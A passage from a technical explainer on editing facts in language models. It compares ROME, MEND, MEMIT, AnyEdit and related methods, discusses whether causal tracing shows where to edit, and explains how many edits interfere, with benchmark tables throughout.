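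The raw gradient's one advantage is that it makes the smallest possible change to the weights for a given shift at the edited key. In this example, with a shift of length 1, the squared entries of its weight change add up to 0.20, compared with 0.31 for ROME. But its average squared effect on ordinary text is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for ROME, so a smaller change to the weights can still have a larger effect on what the layer does.

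The example favours ROME, though. The matrix $C$ measures how common each direction is, but not which prompts mean the same thing. A second neighbour with the key (0, 1) differs from the edited key only in the common first entry. It receives 0.2 of the shift from the raw gradient and 0.5 from ROME, because the correction gives less weight to the first entry, which is the only one that distinguishes the two subjects.

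ROME also fails when a paraphrase differs from the edited prompt in a rare direction. If the key (2, −1) had belonged to a paraphrase, the edit would have had no effect on it. Something similar happens in LLaMA-2, where Yan and colleagues found that the corrected similarity generally fell below 0.4 when the subject was called by another name.

### ROME also uses gradients

ROME finds its value by gradient descent, although researchers often contrast locate-and-edit methods like it with gradient-based editing. If we leave out the random texts and start from $z = Wk^*$, the layer's original output, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ at the first step is the upstream gradient $\delta$ at the subject's last token. The penalty adds nothing at this step because the divergence is at its minimum of zero.

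Suppose that ROME stopped after one plain gradient step of size $\alpha$, and took $C$ to be the identity. Then $v^* - Wk^* = -\alpha\delta$, and the formula gives

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\alpha}{\lVert k^*\rVert^2}\;\delta\,k^{*\top}$$

This is a raw gradient edit restricted to one token. ROME adds a corrected key, a penalty and more steps, up to twenty by default. The extra steps matter because ROME recomputes the gradient at each one, so the updates can account for how the later layers respond as the vector moves away from its starting point.

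ROME takes these steps with Adam, which here only rescales the entries of one vector, so the final weight change still has rank one. When an editor applies Adam to a weight matrix instead, Adam can raise the rank of the update.

### MEND learns the correction

MEND (model editor networks with gradient decomposition, 2021) trains a second network, the editor, to turn the gradient of an ordinary fine-tuning loss into a better weight change. The editor learns from examples of edits how to correct the gradient, so nobody has to specify in advance what is wrong with it.

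The outer-product form makes such an editor affordable. The gradient for one output matrix in GPT-2 Medium has about 4.2 million entries, so a single linear map from one gradient to another would need about 18 trillion weights. One pair of factors has only 5,120 numbers, and a linear map on those needs about 26 million. MEND therefore works on the factors. For each token $i$ of the prompt, the editor $g$ takes in the upstream gradient and the key and returns new versions of both:

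$$(\tilde\delta_i,\ \tilde k_i) = g(\delta_i,\ k_i), \qquad \Delta W = -\eta\sum_i \tilde\delta_i\,\tilde k_i^\top$$

Each training example has a prompt to edit with its new answer $y$, a rephrased prompt $x'$, and an unrelated text $x_{\text{loc}}$. The editor computes $\Delta W$ from the original prompt, and the training loss measures how the edited model behaves on the other two:

$$L = -c\,\log p_{W+\Delta W}(y\mid x') \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\big\|\,p_{W+\Delta W}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

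The first term rewards the editor if the new answer carries over to the rephrasing. The second penalises any change in predictions on the unrelated text, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training adjusts only the editor's weights. Unlike ROME's formula, this loss includes direct information about which prompts should change together.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* reports that training MEND takes less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. Once trained, MEND made 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in 98 seconds, according to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. ROME, which makes its edits one at a time, took 12.3 hours for the same number, or about four seconds each. If training took a full day, MEND would be faster overall than ROME only above about 20,000 edits. These figures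 measure speed, not whether the edits worked.

The editor is also specific to one model. It learns to correct the keys and upstream gradients that this model produces. Training the model further changes both, so an old editor would receive inputs unlike those it learned from. The editor's own edits also change these inputs, but to a lesser degree. ROME's matrix $C$ goes out of date too, but recomputing it takes only forward passes over text.

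Researchers still use MEND as a baseline, and they have to train an editor each time. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), which tests editing on models that take medical images and text, trained its editor in a single pass over the training edits. It used three unrelated examples per edit to keep other answers from changing, and set $c$ to 1.

Side by side, the methods differ in what they write, which inputs trigger it, and where in the prompt they take their key:

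| Method | Column: what the edit writes | Row: which inputs receive it | Token position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient edit | $-\delta_i$ | $k_i^\top$ | Every token |
| Forward pass shifting | $u_t$ | $k^\top$ | Last token of the prompt |
| ROME | $v^* - Wk^*$ | $(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$ | Last token of the subject |
| MEND | $-\tilde\delta_i$ | $\tilde k_i^\top$ | Every token |

### The early comparisons

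In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues published the first large comparison of these methods. They tested single edits from CounterFact on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and scored them by comparing the probabilities of the new and old answers. The standard MEND editor was trained on edits to Wikipedia text, so they also trained one on CounterFact. Constrained fine-tuning, in the table below, limits how far any single weight can move. All figures are percentages.

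| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
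| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was the only method that did well on both paraphrases and neighbours. On GPT-2 XL, the standard MEND editor generalised less than fine-tuning and damaged neighbours slightly more, so its learned correction did not improve on repeated uncorrected steps.

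Training MEND on CounterFact raised generalisation from 65.4% to 97.0%, but specificity fell to 5.5%. This may be because MEND's loss protects only the unrelated texts it samples, and random texts seldom include facts about similar subjects. An editor can then achieve a low loss by making the model give the new answer to any prompt that resembles the edited one. Including facts about similar subjects in the protected texts might have helped.

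Results on zsRE fit this explanation, since its specificity test uses random unrelated facts. In GPT-2 XL, a MEND editor trained on zsRE gave the new answer on 99.3% of rephrased questions, compared with 88.1% for ROME, and left accuracy on unrelated facts almost unchanged. MEND seems to learn the behavior its loss rewards, and the hard part is choosing a loss that covers the prompts one cares about.

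The generated text shows similar differences. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After the MEND edit, the generated text gave his expertise as medicine in one place and credited him with discovering the neutron in another. It also called Robert Millikan, another physicist, a medical scientist. After the ROME edit, the text called Curie the inventor of the first vaccine and still placed Millikan in astronomy, as the unedited model's text wrongly had.

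For 50 edits, 15 volunteers also compared text from ROME with text from constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

ROME's lead can't be attributed to correcting the key alone, because the methods also edit different places, as in the comparison with forward pass shifting. MEND edited several of the last layers and used every token. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at other tokens, generalisation, specificity or both got worse, so its formula doesn't explain its whole advantage. A fairer test would apply fine-tuning, MEND and ROME at the same layer and token.

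### When the answer is long

Each of these edits supplied a name or a short phrase. ROME can take a longer answer as its target, but one vector at one token then has to produce the whole answer. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, argue that one vector is often not enough. A long or unusual answer starts out with a very low probability, so the vector has to cause a large change. The vector's influence also weakens with distance, because later words receive it only through attention.

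They tested the first explanation on Llama3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert many facts at once. In samples of 200 items per category, code and mathematical derivations had lower starting probabilities than simple facts, and the edits worked less well. To test the second, they cut answers to different lengths and found that both the vector's influence and the edit's success declined as the answers grew longer. Starting probability, length and type of text are hard to separate, since a long passage of code is likely to be difficult for all three reasons.

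Jiang and colleagues also present the limit as a mathematical proposition, that an edit can succeed only if the best available vector makes the wanted answer more likely than every other answer. The proposition is true but adds little to their argument. It doesn't show that long answers fail this condition, so the argument depends on the experiments.

Their remedy, AnyEdit, splits the answer into chunks of about 40 tokens and gives each chunk its own vector:

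1. Take the last token before a chunk. For the first chunk this is the end of the prompt, and for later ones it is the end of the previous chunk.
2. Supply the prompt and all the earlier chunks as text, and use gradient descent to find a vector at that token that makes the next chunk likely.
3. When every chunk has a vector, change the weights so that the layer returns each vector for the key at its token.

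The last step uses a least-squares formula like ROME's, extended to several keys. With $r_j$ for the change needed before chunk $j$ and $q_j$ for the corrected key there, the result is again a sum of outer products:

$$\Delta W = \sum_j r_j\,q_j^\top$$

A 100-token answer needs three chunks, so each edited matrix changes by at most rank three. The multi-token version of forward pass shifting described earlier would need a hundred outer products, one for each token. AnyEdit can use fewer because it optimises each vector for a whole chunk instead of using one token's unembedding vector.

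Jiang and colleagues tested this on UnKEBench, a set of 1,000 questions with paragraph-length answers that contradict what models have learned. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much of the target answer appears in the model's answer in the right order. FT-L here fine-tunes selected layers with an ordinary next-token loss. UnKE, a 2024 method, finds one vector at the last token of the prompt and then adjusts all the weights of a block to produce it.

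| Method | Llama3-8B, original question | Llama3-8B, paraphrase | Qwen2.5-7B, original question | Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.7 | 23.5 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| FT-L | 11.4 | 8.5 | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| MEND | 29.2 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 27.9 |
| ROME | 23.7 | 22.4 | 31.5 | 28.1 |
| MEMIT | 30.5 | 28.7 | 38.0 | 34.1 |
| MEMIT with AnyEdit | 93.0 | 85.9 | 94.9 | 80.0 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 78.4 | 91.0 | 67.0 |
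| UnKE with AnyEdit | 99.7 | 85.8 | 98.8 | 82.6 |

On Llama3, ROME left the score on the original questions almost unchanged and slightly lowered the score on paraphrases, while FT-L made both much worse. Splitting the answer into chunks raised MEMIT's score from 30.5 to 93.0. It also lengthened the average edit from about 16 seconds to 21. (The main results give AnyEdit 95.6 on Llama3 paraphrases, but the detailed results list that number under another measure, so 85.9 is probably right.)

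UnKE uses a single vector without chunks and still scored 93.3 on the original questions, which counts against the claim that one vector can't carry a long answer. At this length, part of MEMIT's failure may come from the token it edits, or from changing only the output matrices, rather than from the limits of a single vector. The evidence for chunks is stronger on longer texts. On a set of mathematics, code, poetry, news and chemistry with answers of up to 458 tokens, AnyEdit stayed stable as the answers grew, while UnKE, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all got worse beyond some length.

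Performance fell once chunks grew past a certain length, as one would expect if each vector can steer only a limited stretch of text. Smaller chunks work better but take more time, so Jiang and colleagues recommend 40 tokens as a compromise.

The near-perfect scores measure whether the model can reproduce a text, which it can do without fully knowing the content. When Jiang and colleagues asked Llama3 about individual details in the inserted passages, MEMIT with AnyEdit scored only 41.7, up from 22.6 for MEMIT alone. The score may be low partly because the measure also penalizes correct answers that are worded differently. On another benchmark, built from CounterFact, the same edits scored 95.9 on the original questions and 46.0 on paraphrases.

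The score depends little on whether a text is right, as one of their examples shows. The problem is to find $\log_y(x^4)$ when $\log_x(y^3) = 2$. The correct answer is 6, but the text to insert contains a faulty derivation that ends in 3/8. After an edit with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still worked out 6, which counts as a failed edit. After an edit with AnyEdit, it reproduced the faulty derivation almost word for word, including the wrong answer.

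## Whether finding where a fact is stored tells you where to edit

ROME edits one matrix in the middle of the network because Meng and colleagues concluded that models store facts there. If they were right, an editor can find a fact and then change it. Otherwise, the choice of layer needs some other basis, perhaps the gradient.

### Causal tracing

The evidence in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* comes from causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it takes three runs:

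1. Run the model normally and save every internal vector.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the vector saved from the normal run, and let the later layers continue from there.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which vectors can restore the answer.

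In GPT-2 XL, averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

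Meng and colleagues then restored vectors at the subject while holding the feed-forward layers there at their noisy outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. The effect of the lowest-layer vectors therefore seems to depend on the middle feed-forward layers.

They inferred from this that the middle feed-forward layers take in a subject and return facts about it, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact.

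This map doesn't translate directly into an editing method, because tracing restores vectors that carry the old answer, while an edit changes weights to produce a new one.

### Facts that trace to one layer and edit at another

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests that step fact by fact. Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, so that there was something to locate. For each fact they traced the feed-forward layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and expressed the result as the fraction of the lost probability that came back. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine different layers and computed a rewrite score, the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

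$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

Tracing placed many facts in GPT-J far from layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default. The tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others. If location mattered, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should have been easier to edit there. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success at that layer was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

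A regression gave the same result. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those figures are less striking than they look, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Edits at the last layer necessarily fail, because a change at the subject token there can't affect the prediction. The difference between that layer and the others probably accounts for much of the 94.7%.

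The paraphrase results are a better test because the scores are further from the maximum. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's paraphrase score, and tracing added only 2.4 points. The finding also held for fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL, zsRE, and a different way of locating facts, which sets vectors to zero instead of restoring them. It even held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

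Hase and colleagues then tried to strengthen the relationship between tracing results and edit success by making the editing task more like tracing. Erasing or reinforcing the old answer hardly helped. The relationship was clearest in a variant called fact forcing, which keeps the noise on the subject and trains the model to give the true answer anyway. In this variant, tracing results explained about three more percentage points of the variance in edit success with fine-tuning, but only 0.3 more with ROME.

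Fact forcing has almost no practical use, and even there the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing result. "Does Localization Inform Editing?" recommends ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer. But later layers generally did better on one of the paper's own measures, which checked whether an edited model still found its earlier descriptions of the subject likely.

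### What remains of the case for tracing

ROME used causal tracing to choose which token to edit at as well as which layer, and the evidence supports the choice of token better than the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues accept that ROME does better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, but they note that nobody had tested this fact by fact.

The original argument was also about averages across facts. ROME edits the same layer for every fact, so it doesn't depend on each fact's trace being accurate. Individual traces also vary with the settings. When Hase and colleagues restored fewer layers at once, the peaks moved outward from the middle of the network. A noisy measurement of where a fact is really stored would also correlate weakly with edit success.

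Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer can hold any fact. If so, ROME should succeed across the middle layers. But it also succeeded at layers 1 and 25 of a 28-layer model, well outside the range the conjecture covers.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model accumulates at other layers. This is plausible because attention copies from the residual stream, which is the sum of everything the layers have added at "Messi". ROME also optimises its value vector for whichever layer it edits, so the vector can compensate for the old answer coming from elsewhere.

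It remains puzzling that the choice of which layer to edit matters so little, since later layers expect particular inputs. The two sides also disagree about the background evidence. Meng and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2021), a study of the language model BERT, for the claim that layers can be reordered with little effect. Hase and colleagues cite what is apparently the same study for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

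### Whether a successful edit shows that the fact was there

Researchers also treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama-7B trained to follow instructions. They worked on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. The model has 1,024 heads.

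They first repeated an earlier experiment, selecting the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones and shifting those activations in the direction of the true answers. This made the model's answers more truthful, while a similar shift at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. The difference was highly significant and seemed to confirm that the selected heads were special.

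They then replaced the shift with the best edit they could find, a rank-one weight change trained to favour true answers over false ones and restricted to the chosen heads. At those heads, this worked about as well as training the attention output matrices of the whole model. It was often just as effective at random sets of 16 heads.

A single head could also be enough. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five matched the whole-model training, and none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. If that sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads would each be enough alone.

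A successful edit is evidence for a location only if the edit would have been less likely to succeed elsewhere. Here, edits elsewhere were no less likely to succeed, and the earlier contrast between selected and random heads came mostly from a weak editing method. But the selected heads kept a slight advantage when the model chose between fixed answers instead of writing its own.

This experiment concerns a broad behaviour and attention heads, so its result may not hold for a single fact in a feed-forward layer. But ROME's success at nearly every layer of GPT-J supports the same conclusion. Success at a layer is also poor evidence that the fact was stored there, because ROME searches for the best vector at whatever layer it edits.

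The same problem affects claims about single neurons. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Dai and colleagues coined the term "knowledge neuron" in 2022 and claimed that feed-forward entries store knowledge as well as simple text patterns. They supported this claim by turning chosen neurons up or down and checking that the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. This test shows where the fact is stored only if changing other neurons does not have the same effect.

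### Choosing the layer with gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, looked for the layer where editing works best, setting aside where facts are stored. To find out how much there was to gain, they first edited every fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B using R-ROME, a variant of ROME that computes its averaged keys more consistently. They then compared the best single layer for a whole test set with the best layer for each fact.

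On CounterFact, choosing a layer separately for each fact, rather than using one layer for all of them, raised efficacy (accuracy on the edited prompts) by at most 1.3 percentage points in any of the three models. On WikiBio, a set of corrections to biographical text, the gain was larger, at 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma3-12B. These gains are upper limits, because each fact's layer was chosen after seeing the result. On most test sets, even a perfect method for locating facts could therefore hardly improve efficacy over a single well-chosen layer.

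To find that layer without trying them all, they propose layer gradient analysis (LGA). It computes two gradients for each layer on a small sample of facts, one for the old answer and one for the new, and scores the layer by their inner product:

$$\phi_\ell = \sum_i \big\langle \nabla_{W_\ell} L(\text{question}_i, \text{old}_i),\ \nabla_{W_\ell} L(\text{question}_i, \text{new}_i)\big\rangle$$

The layer with the highest score gets the edit, after LGA discards layers with outlying scores. For a single output matrix and a single token, the outer-product form makes the inner product easy to read. Both answers follow the same prompt and so share a key, which gives

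$$\langle \delta_{\text{old}}k^\top,\ \delta_{\text{new}}k^\top\rangle = \lVert k\rVert^2\;\delta_{\text{old}}^\top\delta_{\text{new}}$$

The score is therefore high where the key vector is long and the two upstream gradients point in similar directions. This similarity is surprising, because raising the probability of one answer leaves less for the other. In the earlier three-token example, the error vectors for "Barcelona" and "Paris" have a negative dot product (−0.26). The gradients can still align because lower layers can change the sign, and if the loss also covers the words of the question, those words contribute the same gradient to both.

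Datta and colleagues' justification doesn't settle why the product should work. They show that if the score is high, a small weight change is enough to lower the new answer's loss by a given amount. But their derivation also gives the exact size of the smallest such change, which is inversely proportional to the length of the new answer's gradient alone. By that argument, one should pick the layer where this gradient is longest. A small weight change also isn't necessarily harmless, as the comparison of raw gradients with ROME showed.

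They tested that simpler rule on WikiBio. They also tested SaLEM, an earlier method that chooses layers from the new answer's gradient. The figures are the percentage of the new text's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly:

| How the layer was chosen | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 68.9 | 88.2 | 68.2 |
| SaLEM | 40.6 | 84.0 | 81.5 |
| Longest gradient for the new answer | 40.6 | 95.6 | 81.2 |
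| LGA | 74.8 | 95.6 | 81.2 |
| Best single layer, by trying them all | 82.6 | 99.1 | 85.4 |

In GPT-2 XL, choosing the layer by the longest gradient led to one where editing worked badly. In the other two models, this rule did exactly as well as LGA, presumably because both rules chose the same layers. The advantage of using both gradients in this test therefore comes only from GPT-2 XL.

LGA did better than tracing in all three, but it did not find the best layer. On zsRE paraphrases in GPT-2 XL, random layers averaged 59.2%, tracing gave 74.7% and LGA gave 81.5%. Trying every layer on a small sample led to one that gave 88.2%. LGA closed about half the gap between tracing and this full search, and ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than the search.

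LGA's average lead over tracing is modest. It improved the combined score by 1.9% across three editing methods on GPT-2 XL. On WikiRecent, a set of recent facts, LGA did slightly worse than SaLEM in GPT-2 XL and slightly worse than tracing in LLaMA2-7B.

### Three different places

The disagreement is easier to follow if one keeps apart where a model stores a fact, where the gradient is large and where a weight change works. Each has its own measurement, and none of them can stand in for another. In GPT-2 XL they give these answers:

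| Question | Measurement | Answer in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model carry the old answer? | Causal tracing | Subject's last token, strongest at layer 15 |
| Where is the loss most sensitive? | Length of the upstream gradient | Subject's tokens up to about layer 12, then the prompt's last token up to about layer 24 |
| Where does an edit change the answer? | Editing and testing | R-ROME works best at layers 15 to 19, depending on the test set |

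The traced peak is close to the best editing layers in this model, so the average trace gave Meng and colleagues a good starting point. However, tracing measures storage only indirectly, because it shows which vectors carry the answer, not which weights produced it. A large gradient shows only that a small change there would shift this one answer.

Where a change works also depends on the measure. These are the best layers for R-ROME on CounterFact in Datta and colleagues' tests, numbered from 0:

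| Measure | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 18 | 4 | 35 |
| Paraphrases | 18 | 15 | 40 |
| Neighbouring subjects unchanged | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Questions one reasoning step away | 15 | 3 | 0 |

No single layer is best for every editing goal. In GPT-2 XL, an edit at the subject in the last layer, layer 47, leaves neighbours alone because it usually has no effect on anything. In Gemma3-12B, the best layer for paraphrases is near the top, and the best layer for reasoning questions is the first.

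### Editing at the relation, or in two regions

The choice of token involves a similar trade-off. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing in *Relation Also Knows*, but added the noise to the words for the relation, such as "is a citizen of". The strongest effects moved to the last token of the relation, which is also the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a feed-forward output there recovered an average of 2.23 percentage points across all layers, compared with 0.04 at the subject's last token.

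Part of this contrast is automatic. Noise on words after the subject can't alter the subject's vectors, so restoring those vectors changes nothing. Still, the result shows that the location that tracing identifies depends on which words one corrupts.

Their editing method, RETS, edits a later layer than ROME does (RETS uses layer 36 in GPT-2 XL) and takes its key from the relation's last token. Keys at this token are similar for different subjects, so RETS adds a constraint by replacing ROME's matrix $C$ of ordinary keys with $C + K_pK_p^\top$, where the columns of $K_p$ are keys from prompts about other subjects. This gives less weight to the directions those keys share with the edited prompt's key.

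Liu and colleagues also added a measure to CounterFact, which checks whether other facts about the edited subject survive. All figures are percentages, scored by comparing two answers:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Other subjects unchanged | Same subject, other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
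| GPT-2 XL | RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

The standard measures miss ROME's weak point. After ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model also gives answers related to Britain when asked about his wife. One would expect this from an edit that takes its key at the subject's last token.

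An edit at the relation has the opposite problem, because it changes answers about other subjects. Without the constraint, RETS left only 35.1% of these answers intact in GPT-2 XL. The constraint restores most of them, but RETS still generalises much less well than ROME, and the edited model's text is more repetitive.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, object that tracing can only follow the old answer, because the new answer's probability starts too close to zero to fall much. They used the logit lens to compare the ranks of both answers across the layers of LLaMA-7B, averaged over 10,000 prompts. In the low layers, the old answer rose in rank at the subject's last token while the new one barely moved. In the middle layers, both rose at the end of the prompt. In the higher layers, the old answer gained probability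 and the new one fell back.

Their method, JEEP, therefore edits low layers at the subject and high layers at the end of the prompt. On 10,000 CounterFact edits made together in LLaMA-7B, it compared with edits to one region as follows:

| Layers edited | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low only | 98.4 | 80.6 | 76.3 | 84.1 |
| High only | 89.8 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 66.3 |
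| Both | 99.8 | 85.4 | 75.7 | 85.9 |

Adding the high layers helped mainly with paraphrases, and the overall gain of 1.8 points is small given the extra changes to the model. Most of the editing effect comes from the low layers, which is consistent with the usual practice of locate-and-edit methods.

The two edits also have to be compatible. When Shi and colleagues optimised and applied the edit to the low layers first, then did the same for the high layers, the harmonic mean fell to 83.3, below the result for editing the low layers alone.

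## Storing many facts without damage

One edit that slightly shifts the answer to a neighbouring prompt may do no visible harm. After thousands of edits to the same matrix, the shifts add up, and the model can lose the new answers as well as the old ones.

### How edits interfere

Suppose an editor adds $n$ outer products to one matrix, each scaled so that edit $j$ on its own would shift the layer's output by $r_j$ at its own key $k_j$. By the dot-product rule, the output at the key $k_i$ then shifts by

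$$r_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{k_j^\top k_i}{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}\,r_j$$

The first term is the edit we want, and the sum is interference from the other edits. For the keys (2, 1) and (2, −1) from the earlier example, the output at each key also moves by 0.6 times the shift meant for the other.

The damage from many edits depends on how much their keys overlap. Each key in GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 entries. If the keys pointed in random directions, the cosine between two of them would typically be about 1/64. Interference from unrelated shifts of equal length partly cancels, so its length grows with the square root of the number of edits. It would reach half the length of the intended shift at about 1,000 edits and the full length at about 4,100. If every pair of keys had a cosine of 0.2 instead, the interference would reach the full length at 25 edits. If those edits also all pushed towards the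 same token, the interference would not cancel and would reach the full length at five edits.

### How many facts fit in a layer

Interference can be as large as the wanted shift without changing the answer, because "Paris" only has to outscore every other token. In the random case, the error spreads over 1,024 output directions, so little of it lies along any one token's vector. By a rough calculation with random token vectors, one such matrix can hold at most about 190,000 facts, or one for every 22 weights. The number of weights needed is proportional to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

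The same logarithm appears in the general theory, because recording which of $F$ values belongs to each of $F$ keys takes about $F\log_2 F$ bits. If each weight holds a limited number of bits, any network needs on the order of $F\log F$ weights. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues describe how to construct feed-forward layers that achieve this scaling without training. The first part of their layer maps each key to a short code with about $\log F$ entries, and the second expands the code into the value.

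Earlier constructions needed more than 100 times as many weights as layers trained by gradient descent, even when keys and values were evenly spread. They failed when keys and values were unevenly spread, as they are in real language models. Dugan and colleagues' construction also handles uneven vectors, and its layers scale like trained ones. Gradient descent can therefore store facts about as densely as theory allows, at least in how the number of weights grows with the number of facts. This result does not show what one uncorrected gradient step can do.

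They also found that capacity depends on how tightly the values crowd together. A measure of this crowding predicted the capacity of both trained and constructed layers with an $R^2$ above 0.97. Spacing the values further apart let the layers store more facts, but transformers then had more trouble using them.

In one demonstration, researchers replaced the whole feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer with one trained on different facts, and the model gave the new answers without further training. When 10% of the facts changed, this swap scored twice as high as ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. However, the researchers had removed the residual connections and fixed parts of the attention layer so that only the feed-forward layer could store the facts. In an ordinary language model, the feed-forward layer does much besides storing facts, and nobody has a clean replacement for it.

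### MEMIT: solving for all the edits together

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, reduces interference by computing the weight change for a whole batch of facts at once. Put the keys to edit side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the shifts they need as the columns of $R$. With $C$ again the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, MEMIT minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta W k_i - r_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top)$$

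The first term measures how far each edit falls short, and the second how much the layer's output changes on ordinary text. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*:

$$\Delta W = R\,K^\top(\lambda C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

The term $KK^\top$ captures the overlap between the edited keys, and the inverse compensates for it. For the earlier keys (2, 1) and (2, −1), with $\lambda C$ equal to the identity, each edit receives 0.78 of its own shift and 0.11 of the other's, compared with 1 and 0.6 from the plain sum of outer products. This removes most of the interference but leaves each edit short of its target.

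For a single edit, the formula simplifies to ROME's direction with a smaller step. The layer moves by the fraction

$$\frac{s}{\lambda + s}, \qquad s = k^\top C^{-1}k$$

of the required shift. Averaged over ordinary keys, $s$ equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical $\lambda$, so one layer would move only about halfway to its target.

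MEMIT makes up the difference by editing several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the residual stream at layer 8, at the subject's last token.
2. Subtract the current vector there to get the remaining gap.
3. Edit layer 3 so that it contributes one sixth of the gap.
4. Run the model again, measure the new gap, and edit layer 4 to contribute one fifth of it. Continue until layer 8, which has to supply everything that is left.

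Meng and colleagues tested 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, scored by comparing the new and old answers. ROME made its edits one after another, and the other methods made theirs together. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
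| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

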